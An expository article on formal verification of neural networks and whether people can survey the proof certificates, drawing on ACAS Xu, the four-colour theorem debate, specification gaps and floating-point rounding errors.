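# Can people check a formal proof about a neural network? Surveyable verification certificates

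## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that seeks mathematical proofs about the behaviour of trained neural networks. A typical proof guarantees that, for every input in a stated set, the network's output meets a stated condition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes how the field began with networks that control autonomous systems. It later expanded to other properties, such as robustness, which requires that a small change to an input cause only a small change in the output. Software finds nearly all of the proofs, and its developers have competed annually in VNN-COMP since 2020.

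### A network small enough to write out

A feedforward neural network is a function that computes its output in layers. The first layer holds the inputs. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the preceding layer's values by constants called weights, sums the products, and adds another constant called the bias. Units in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and output layers, then apply a simple non-linear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many examples, and verification starts once they no longer change.

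The non-linear function in most of the networks below is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(x, 0). It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Its graph has two straight pieces, one for the active phase, where the output equals the input, and one for the inactive phase, where the output is zero.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, a paper on a verification program of that name, illustrate their method on a network with three inputs, two ReLUs and one output. All its biases are zero:

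- f1 = ReLU(i1 − i2)
- f2 = ReLU(2·i2 + i3)
- o = f2 − f1

For the input (0, 1, 1), f1 is ReLU(−1) = 0 and f2 is ReLU(3) = 3, so the output o is 3.

### From specification to query

A specification is the formal statement that someone wants to prove. It consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the small network, let the allowed inputs be those with i1, i2 and i3 between 0 and 1, and let the condition be that the output stays above −2. Cordeiro and colleagues give the general form as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P(x) means that x is an allowed input, and Q is the condition on the output.

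Verification software works on the negation of this statement. A verification query is the question of whether some allowed input makes the network violate the specification, meaning an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. For the small network, the question is whether any values of i1, i2 and i3 between 0 and 1 make o less than or equal to −2. The answer is SAT ("satisfiable") if a violating input exists and UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") if none does. The network's owner usually hopes for UNSAT, because it means the guarantee holds.

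The answer for the small network is UNSAT, and a person can see why. Since i1 is at most 1 and i2 is at least 0, i1 − i2 is at most 1, and so is f1. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so f2 is at least 0. The output f2 − f1 is therefore at least −1, which is above −2. This argument covers all of the infinitely many points in the input cube at once.

If the specification instead required the output to stay above −1, the answer would be SAT, because the input (1, 0, 0) gives f1 = 1, f2 = 0 and an output of exactly −1. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input, without knowing how it was found. An UNSAT answer has no such witness, because no finite list of inputs shows that all the others satisfy the specification. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) starts from this asymmetry. At the time, verifiers typically reported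 that no error existed without providing anything people could check.

Even the easy half, checking a violating input, needs some care because computer arithmetic rounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organisers re-ran every reported violating input in one fixed software environment. They separately classified results that violated the specification only when the outputs were allowed a tolerance of 0.0001. A tool received full points for such a result, but the organisers did not count it against a rival tool that had answered UNSAT.

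### ACAS Xu, and what testing leaves open

The field's standard benchmark is based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had used a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to manoeuvres, but the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading relative to the home aircraft, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and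 strong right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and about 13,000 weights and biases.

Engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote specifications for these networks. Under one of these, Property 3, a network must never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the home aircraft. Formally, the property consists of an interval for each of the five inputs and a constraint on the five scores.

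Testing is the usual way to gain confidence in such a system, and earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to prove the absence of faulty behaviour, because the networks compute a continuous function and each test checks only one point of it. For the small network, for example, the claim that the output always stays above −0.99 is false, but the counterexamples fill a corner around (1, 0, 0) that makes up only about one eighteen-millionth of the cube. A set of 1.5 million random inputs would miss that corner entirely more than nine times out of ten.

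A good tester would direct the search for a violation instead of drawing inputs at random. Most tools in the competition begin this way, often by following the slope of the network's output downhill. On this network, such a search would reach the corner almost at once. Directed search finds many real faults, but when it finds none, a violation may still exist where it didn't look. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, contains violating inputs deliberately hidden where standard searches have trouble finding them.

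### Verifiers and case splits

A verifier is a program that takes a query and searches for a violating input or for a proof that there is none. Many verifiers use the fact that a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming algorithms can quickly determine whether these have a common solution. When a verifier cannot determine which phase a ReLU is in, it can make a case split, which replaces the query with two new ones, one assuming the active phase and the other the inactive phase. The original query is UNSAT if both new queries are.

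Verifying the small network takes one case split, on whether the first ReLU is active. The second ReLU is always active because the sum 2·i2 + i3 cannot be negative. If the first is active, the output is 3·i2 + i3 − i1, which is at least −1. If the first is inactive, the output is 2·i2 + i3, which is at least 0. The output therefore cannot reach −2 in either case.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. For one ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, that is a 91-digit number. Verifiers check far fewer cases because they keep narrowing the range of values that each unit can take, and a narrow enough range fixes a ReLU's phase without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed the phases of all the rest. Even so, on the first ACAS Xu property, their verifier, Reluplex, took about 1.5 million case splits and 110 hours of computation in total to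 prove UNSAT for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

The search has become much faster since then, and for ACAS Xu, at least, getting an answer is no longer the difficulty. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers answered all of them, and that 139 of the specifications held and 47 did not. The competition also included networks with tens of millions of weights.

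### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if its answers are always right, meaning that a violating input exists when it returns SAT and none exists when it returns UNSAT. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns one of the two. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes stops with "unknown", which is inconvenient but harmless. A wrong UNSAT is worse because it looks the same as a correct one.

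The 2026 field included tools with each of these shortcomings, which were openly acknowledged. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, looks for a violation, then computes rough bounds on the outputs, and answers "unknown" if the bounds are too loose to decide. It settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. SobolBox samples a network at many points, refines the most extreme ones, and returns UNSAT if the sampled outputs stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It settled 157 ACAS Xu queries without a penalty, but received two penalties for incorrect results on a benchmark of image-generating networks.

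These tools are unsound or incomplete by design. A verifier whose method is sound in theory can also give wrong results because of programming errors or rounding, since most verifiers use fast approximate arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen tools as having at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid violating input. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result. Agate, a new tool, had the most, with 955, and its developer traced some of them to a late bug that garbled its violating inputs. The organisers could catch errors of that kind by running the network on those inputs. But a false UNSAT is accepted as a guarantee unless another tool produces a violating input for the same query or the benchmark's designers knew the answer in advance.

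Users also can't easily fall back on reading the verifier's code. Vibecheck's developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. It took second place and has no incorrect results on the list, but this excellent record is the same kind of evidence that testing provides, only about the verifier instead of the network.

### Certificates and proof checkers

A certificate is a record that a verifier produces so that others can check its UNSAT answer without trusting the verifier. In the form that Isac and colleagues developed from 2022 onwards, it consists of the tree of case splits and evidence that each final case is impossible. A proof checker is a second program that reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. The checker is much simpler than the verifier because it does not have to search for anything.

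PICID's certificates, for instance, go to Carcara, a checker that other researchers wrote for logic solvers in general. Isac and colleagues trust it more than their own verifier because it applies fine-grained rules, calculates with exact numbers, and has far less code. They add that nobody has formally verified Carcara itself, so people must still trust a program, though a smaller one.

Few verifiers produce certificates so far, and those that do are slower or handle smaller networks than the competition's leaders. Someone who receives a guarantee about a network in 2026 will therefore often get only the word UNSAT and the name of the tool. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates from every competition entrant as a longer-term goal.

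Even when a certificate exists, it may be too long for anyone to read. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of certificates for 82 ACAS Xu queries with the answer UNSAT. On average, each contained about 302,000 pieces of evidence, each a list of numbers. The best method of removing unnecessary steps reduced the average to about 53,000. At one piece a minute, eight hours a day, a reader would need 110 working days to get through the shortened version, for a network of only 300 ReLUs. The argument for the small network established the same kind of conclusion in four sentences. Philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether the longer argument, which no person has followed, counts as a proof. Someone who receives the ACAS Xu guarantee has a specification, an answer, and a file that one program wrote and another accepted.

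## Deciding what a person has to survey

The dispute over proofs that no person has followed began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, and philosophers soon disagreed about what kind of proof it was.

### The four-colour proof

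Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If any map needs five colours, there is a smallest map that does, and they had to show that no such map can exist. Alfred Kempe had tried this in 1879. He showed that the smallest map would contain a region with two, three, four or five neighbours, then tried to rule out each of these four configurations. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood discovered that Kempe's argument failed for five neighbours.

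Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan but used 1,478 configurations instead of four. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, quotes their estimate that a person would need a month or two to check that a smallest five-colour map must contain one of these configurations. Ruling out the configurations took more than 1,200 hours of computer time. One of the larger ones had 199,291 colourings. The referees checked the first part from Appel and Haken's notes and the second with an independent computer program.

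Like the proof of the four-colour theorem, a proof of UNSAT by case splits rules out a counterexample case by case, so the philosophical arguments about the four-colour proof apply to proofs about neural networks with little change.

### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko set out the best-known objection in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He gave three marks of a mathematical proof:

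- It is convincing, so that mathematicians who study it come to believe the conclusion.
- It is surveyable, so that members of the mathematical community can check it and comprehend it as a whole, even if this takes months.
- It is formalizable, so that someone could in principle rewrite it as a chain of steps in a formal logical system.

Tymoczko considered the four-colour proof convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because a computer ruled out the 1,478 configurations and no mathematician has gone through that step. He described the computer run as a "well-thought-out experiment" that fills a gap in an otherwise traditional proof.

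Tymoczko illustrated the point with Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so gifted that colleagues accept his word for results too long for them to check. They write "Simon says" to justify steps in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" is the same kind of justification. If mathematicians trust computers and not Simon, it is because engineering and experience give them evidence that the hardware and the program are reliable. He concluded that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, meaning through experience, and with less certainty than a theorem whose proof they can survey. He also imagined a supercomputer reporting an incomprehensibly long proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself, and asked whether mathematicians would give up arithmetic or doubt the computer.

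Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, note that Tymoczko used the word "survey" inconsistently, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They recommend a distinction that O. Bradley Bassler drew in 2006. A proof has local surveyability if a person can check each step, and global surveyability if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. A proof can have one without the other. For example, a patient reader could confirm any one of the 302,000 pieces of evidence in an average ACAS Xu certificate without understanding how together they prove the guarantee. The definition used from here on requires both kinds. An argument is surveyable if a person, or a group sharing the work, can go through it in feasible time and see that it establishes its conclusion.

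### Long proofs and many readers

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Surveyability helps people find out whether a proof is correct, but an unsurveyable proof without errors is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Surveyability is also a matter of degree and depends on the reader. An argument that a professor finds easy is still a proof even if a student can't follow it. Mathematicians have long used pencil and paper, log tables and calculators to extend what they can check, and Teller saw the computer as another such tool.

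Others pointed out that mathematicians had always accepted proofs by cases. Swart (1980) divided such proofs into three tasks: showing that the theorem holds if every case has a certain property, listing all the cases, and confirming that each one has the property. The logic is the same whether the list is short enough to check in one's head or so long that only a computer can get through it. Long calculations by hand are not obviously safer. Appel recalled that at an early presentation of his and Haken's proof, people over forty could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while people under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculations. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, did find an error in the part of the proof meant for human checking, which Appel and Haken then repaired.

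Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer run made the four-colour proof depend on experience, but denied that this was new. Their example was the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives fifty pairs that each add up to 101, so the total is 5,050. Even here, they argued, anyone who relies on the calculation must assume that the method is sound, that the procedure implements it correctly, that the person or machine follows the procedure correctly, and that the reported result is the one actually obtained. Someone who receives a guarantee about a network must make the same four assumptions, whether Teller or Tymoczko was right about how to classify the four-colour proof. Neither classification determines whether a particular certificate is free of errors.

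In *The Taming of the True* (1997), Neil Tennant proposed a more practical remedy: dividing a long proof among many readers. One reader would need about 110 working days to check each of the shortened ACAS Xu certificates described earlier, so 110 readers could check one in a day. But all 82 queries would take about 9,000 reader-days, even at one minute per piece, which is optimistic when the reader has to multiply out a list of numbers. People also make mistakes in repetitive work, and readers who misjudged only one piece in 10,000 would make about five mistakes in each shortened certificate. Each reader would see only a fragment, so somebody else would have to make sure that the fragments cover every case. Tennant's proposal works well for proofs somewhat too long for one person, but most network certificates are much longer than that.

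### Relying on a computer's result

Tyler Burge took a different approach in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain it by comparison with memory. A mathematician writing a proof relies on her memory of having already proved a lemma, a smaller result used in the proof. She doesn't first test whether her memory is reliable, and her paper doesn't list its reliability as a premise. Burge held that she is entitled to believe what she remembers unless she has a reason to doubt it. He called memory a resource for rationality, and thought a computer could be one too if it carries out human reasoning in a way that people understand. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each stage, so on this view its output gave them the same kind of knowledge as a traditional proof.

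This account explains what is wrong with relying on Simon. His colleagues do not understand how he reasons, so his past successes give them only inductive evidence, like a good weather forecaster's record. Duede and Davey say the same of modern AI systems, but they add that a proof checker can solve this problem. Suppose an AI system writes a formal proof too long for anyone to read, and a simple, well-understood program checks it line by line. People can then know the theorem through the checker, even if nobody understands how the AI system found the proof.

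A network's owner has good reason to want a certificate as well as an answer. Burge's entitlement lapses when there is a reason for doubt, and the faulty results in the 2026 competition gave reason to doubt many verifiers. If a checker accepts the certificate, the owner has grounds for belief that don't depend on the verifier's record. But an owner who has never looked at the checker's code still depends on the people who have, whereas Appel and Haken understood their own program.

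### Proofs that no community reads

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), published the same year as Tymoczko's article. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. An author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. If the result survives, readers restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other work. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years until another mathematician, rather than a formal system, found the error.

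De Millo and colleagues thought that nothing similar could happen to a proof about a program. They called such proofs "long and involved but shallow", and thought nobody would read one for pleasure or explain one to a friend. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer learns that the program matches its specification, but not how it behaves in cases the specification doesn't cover. Worse, designers who trust the message might remove other safeguards. De Millo and colleagues also rejected the idea that many small, readable proofs could be combined into a proof about a large system. Changing a single line can alter a program's behaviour completely, so they saw no reason to expect a proof about one version to help with the next.

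The article drew letters, which the journal printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, and the argument has never quite ended. The title of Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach?*, comes from a complaint that reached him when Harry Lewis chose the original article for a book of classic computer science papers. De Millo and colleagues had predicted that a real program would never earn the message "VERIFIED". The most effective answer came in 2009, when Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof about seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines.

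One of the article's examples also supports machine checking. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, had announced contradictory results after long calculations. They exchanged proofs, and although each group was eager to find the other's mistake, neither could. A third group then proved the American result in another way, which shifted opinion toward it but did not locate the error. Expert readers are worst at checking proofs that depend on long calculations, and certificates for networks consist almost entirely of calculation.

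The objection about change is harder to answer. Retraining usually alters most of a network's weights, and a certificate for the old weights proves nothing about the new ones. An owner who updates a network every month needs a new certificate each time, and studying the last one may not help a person check the next.

### Small kernels

Mathematicians responded to unsurveyable proofs by making the checking more formal. A proof assistant is a program in which people write proofs in a formal language, often with automated help. It satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small, independent program can check the proofs it produces. In many proof assistants, a small core called the kernel does this job and checks every step. The rest of the software can be large, experimental and full of bugs, because a correct kernel rejects any invalid proof it constructs.

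Georges Gonthier used this approach to complete a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. The kernel that accepted it also checks proofs in many other areas, so people no longer had to trust programs written only for map colouring. In 1998, Thomas Hales had announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. His proof relied on extensive computation, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain that it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led the Flyspeck project, which finished a formal proof in 2014.

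Neither formal proof is surveyable, since each is longer than the argument it replaced. But the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish the intended theorem, became smaller. It includes the kernel, the axioms, the software and hardware that run the kernel, and the formal statement of the theorem. Even a small kernel can contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) acknowledges that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has had a soundness bug, which is an error that can let a false statement through.

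Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, does not think a theorem that has passed such a check is still partly an experimental result, although he agrees that people must take some of it on faith. He points out that extensive numerical calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Similarly, running a network on a million inputs and finding no violation is an experiment. Checking a certificate can still go wrong, but if everything works as intended, the result covers every allowed input.

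### Being convinced and understanding why

In 2026, mathematicians often accept that an AI-written proof is correct once it has passed a checker, but many do not consider the work finished. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a statement of "full confidence" from two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Xena warns that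 AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and reports that nobody had yet run them systematically on the hundreds of mathematics papers OpenAI released in October. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand their work because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors may use AI if they disclose it, but they must put their names to the work, submit no more than five papers each, and record a video explaining each paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

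Eamon Duede's two articles are compatible. A checker can give people knowledge that a theorem is true, as he argued with Davey, and still leave them without the insight that he and De Toffoli find missing from the Riemann proof. William Thurston drew the same distinction in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. He believed that few people had really doubted Appel and Haken's result on the four-colour theorem, and that people were unhappy with it because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

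Hamami and Morris (2023) argue in *Understanding in Mathematics* that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. A reader who understands a proof can explain what each part is for, as well as confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

For the small network in the previous section, the short argument for the guarantee was that f1 is at most 1 and f2 is at least 0, so the output f2 − f1 cannot reach −2. A reader can see from it that the range of the third input, i3, is irrelevant, because i3 affects only f2, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The guarantee would still hold if i3 could be −5, or if retraining changed the weights that feed into f2. The proof by case split treats the second ReLU as always active, which depends on i3 being at least 0, so the verifier would need to produce a new proof if that range changed. The two arguments are equally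 convincing about the original query, but the owner can see which changes are safe only from the short one.

### Three standards

People who ask for a surveyable guarantee may therefore want quite different things. The following standards differ in what a person goes through and what a machine does:

- In a full survey, a person or a group goes through every step of the proof and sees that the steps establish the conclusion.
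- In a checker survey, a person reads the specification and the code of the proof checker, and the checker goes through the certificate.
- In an outline survey, a person reads a few meaningful lemmas and sees that together they imply the specification, while a machine checks the details of each lemma.

With a full survey, the owner does not have to trust any verifier or checker, and it is the only standard that preserves a proof in Tymoczko's traditional sense. It is realistic for the three-input network but for few networks that anyone would deploy. Even with enough readers, their mistakes may be a greater risk than a bug in a well-tested checker.

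A checker survey gives the owner strong grounds for believing that a particular network satisfies a particular specification. Burge, Teller, and Duede and Davey would be content with that. Tymoczko could accept the result too, but would insist that people know it partly through experience. A checker survey suits a regulator who needs a reliable yes or no on whether to approve a fixed network for a fixed use. It would not satisfy De Millo and colleagues, because nobody reads the proof, but the social process they describe can apply to the checker. Thousands of people can use the same checker, read its code and report its errors, even though few will ever look at a particular certificate. An owner who cannot read code can rely on that community, although this is weaker than reading the checker oneself. The owner still doesn't learn why the network behaves well, or whether the next version will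 also behave well.

An outline survey offers some of that understanding. For the three-input network, the lemmas would be "f1 never exceeds 1" and "f2 is never negative". For Property 3 of ACAS Xu, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, an engineer might hope for two lemmas like these:

- If the intruder is slightly to the left, "strong right" scores lower than "clear of conflict".
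- If the intruder is straight ahead or slightly to the right, "strong left" scores lower than "clear of conflict".

Since the system issues the advisory with the lowest score, the two lemmas would imply the property. These lemmas are invented and may be false of the real networks, but an engineer could compare them with how a pilot ought to turn, discuss them with colleagues, and test them again after retraining. Thurston, Hamami and Morris would probably welcome such an outline because it states the plan of the proof. It would also help engineers who maintain a network and investigators who need to know, after an accident, which part of an argument failed. De Millo and colleagues could hardly object that nobody would discuss it, but they would still doubt that readable outlines exist for large systems.

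The standard needs the word "meaningful" because every proof by cases can be trivially outlined in two lemmas, that the list of cases is complete and that every case is impossible. These lemmas are short and imply the result, but they would fit any network and any specification. A useful lemma has to state something about this network that a person could have doubted, and no single lemma should leave nearly all the work of the proof inside it. The four-colour proof does only moderately well by this measure. Its first lemma, that every smallest five-colour map contains one of the 1,478 configurations, expresses a real idea about maps. The computer does nearly all the remaining work, which is to prove the second lemma, that none of these configurations can occur in such a map.

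Finding good lemmas for a trained network is much harder than running a checker, since nobody designed the network around them. Researchers have found some by studying how a network computes its answer, mostly for very small networks. A machine must still check the lemmas and the final step from them to the specification, because an outline that sounds reasonable can be wrong. Kempe's proof of the four color theorem was accepted for eleven years before anyone published the error.

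## Reading the statement that was proved

A proof can be free of errors and still establish something other than what its owner wanted, so full, checker and outline surveys all require a person to read the specification. The best time to read it is before any work on the proof, since nobody needs to check a proof of the wrong property. Most network specifications take only a few lines of mathematical notation. It is harder to work out which inputs they cover and how the symbols relate to the system that will run.

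### Local robustness

Local robustness is a common specification for networks that sort inputs into classes, such as images of handwritten digits. The network outputs a score for each class, and its label for an image is the class with the highest score. Local robustness around an image x means:

for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then label(x′) = label(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the images x and x′, and ε is a small number chosen by whoever writes the specification. The formula means that every image within distance ε of x gets the same label as x.

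The specification can hold even if the label is wrong, as when a network classifies a 7 as a 1 and does the same for all nearby images. It also covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Covering 10,000 test images takes 10,000 separate statements, and the next image from a camera will probably fall outside all of them. Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use. But as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, that set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people settle for small regions around known examples.

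The meaning of ε depends on how the specification measures distance. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Euclidean distance, with ε = 0.3 for the MNIST digit images, which have 28 × 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. One pixel alone may therefore change by 0.3, or all 784 may change by about 0.011 each, which is less than three of the 256 grey levels. Other specifications define distance as the largest change to any single pixel, so with ε = 0.3 every pixel could change by almost a third of the full range. Under either definition, if a digit is shifted one pixel to the side, the guarantee usually no longer covers the image, because pixels along the digit's edge change by much more than 0.3.

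### Property 3 of ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues published the formal version of Property 3, the rule against "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It allows only inputs that meet all of these conditions:

- The distance to the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
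- The intruder's heading relative to the home aircraft is at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) is exactly head-on.
- The home aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, which is about 670 miles per hour.
- The intruder is flying at 960 feet per second or more.

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

The formal property covers much less than the English wording suggests. The guarantee doesn't apply to an intruder 3,000 feet away or to one flying at half the speed, even if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Even at the lowest speeds allowed, two approaching aircraft cross the 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds. The heading condition is also asymmetric. Headings run from −π to π, and the property requires a heading of at least 3.10, so it excludes an intruder with a heading of −3.12, which is only about 1.2 degrees from head-on.

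The condition on the outputs is also weak. It rules out one advisory and accepts the other four, so a network that advised turning towards the intruder could satisfy it. The condition covers only the advice that one network gives at one moment, not whether the sensors are accurate or whether the turn prevents a collision.

### From metres to network inputs

Networks learn best when all their inputs have a similar scale, so engineers convert each measurement to a number near zero before the network receives it. The verifier works with these converted numbers instead of feet or radians. In the ACAS Xu query files, the distance range of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes roughly −0.3035 to −0.2986. A pilot who could object to the range in feet could hardly judge it in this form.

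VNN-LIB, the standard file format for queries, makes the statement harder to read. Cordeiro and colleagues show that a robustness specification that fits on one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, because the format needs separate entries for every pixel. The person writing the file also has to negate the specification by hand, so the file describes a violation instead of the guarantee.

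Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network's numbers to proofs about the system around it. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a varying crosswind. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. The proof has three parts:

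1. If the controller obeys a certain rule about metres, the car stays on the road.
2. If the network obeys a corresponding rule about its own inputs and outputs, the controller obeys the rule about metres.
3. This network obeys the rule about its inputs and outputs.

People can prove the first part in a proof assistant, and a verifier can prove the third. The embedding gap is in the second.

The rule about metres applies when the current reading c and the previous reading p are both between −3.25 and 3.25. It requires v + 2c − p to stay between −1.25 and 1.25, where v is the network's output. The car's software converts a reading of z metres to (z + 4)/8, so the limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted current and previous readings, then c = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4, so v + 2c − p = v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. The verifier therefore checks in one query whether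 16x₀ − 8x₁ + v can be 2.75 or less, and in another whether it can be 5.25 or more.

Vehicle is a specification language and compiler that does this conversion automatically. The user writes the rule once, in metres, and supplies the conversion formula. Vehicle produces queries for the verifier Marabou, a training objective that makes the network more likely to satisfy the rule, and a version of the rule for the proof assistant Agda. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back to metres. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translation into queries is sound, but they have not proved this for the translation into Agda. A reader who relies on the soundness proof for the queries can check the value in metres, 3.25, without checking the converted value, 0.90625.

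Vehicle can't help when nobody can write the rule even in human terms. For example, nobody has a formula that picks out the images containing a pedestrian, so "the network detects every pedestrian" cannot be a specification. A typical substitute is local robustness around photographs that people have labelled "pedestrian", which covers only those photographs and their close neighbours. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not easily apply to computer vision or language for this reason.

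### Real numbers and running programs

Most verifiers prove theorems about networks that calculate with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after nearly every operation. The order of additions can change the result, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

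*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a statement that is true of a mathematical function but false of the program that computes it. The function SoftSign, defined as x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 when x is roughly three millionths larger.

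Errors like this can invalidate guarantees. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented efficient ways to find inputs that contradict the answers of two verifiers. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier can prevent the errors that come from its own rounding, but it does not prevent rounding in the network itself.

Murray showed this with a robustness certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that uses exact arithmetic. The certifier computes the margin, the gap between the highest score and a rival's score. It also computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the image changes. Within distance ε of the image, the margin can shrink by at most L × ε, so the label cannot change if the margin over every rival is larger than L × ε. The constant usually overstates the network's sensitivity, which might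 leave enough room for rounding errors.

Murray found false certificates for all three image networks trained in the normal way, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual values, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search found none among the test images. Murray then altered the networks as a dishonest supplier might. In the MNIST network, Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. With real numbers, the change makes almost no difference, and the certifier calculates the same L. In floating-point arithmetic, the huge intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 out of 10,000. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found an image within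 distance 0.3 that got a different label. For an altered network that classifies small colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

The gap is therefore a serious concern for someone who received such a network and its certificate from a stranger, but a minor one for whoever trained it. Murray's remedy is a stricter test that requires the margin to exceed L × ε plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere within distance ε. Murray proved the theory behind the test in the proof assistant Rocq. The new certifier rejects every false certificate from these experiments and takes milliseconds per image. It approves somewhat fewer images, though the loss is noticeable only on the colour photographs. However, the certifier is an unverified Python program, and the theory applies to simple layered networks whose hidden functions, like ReLU, add no rounding.

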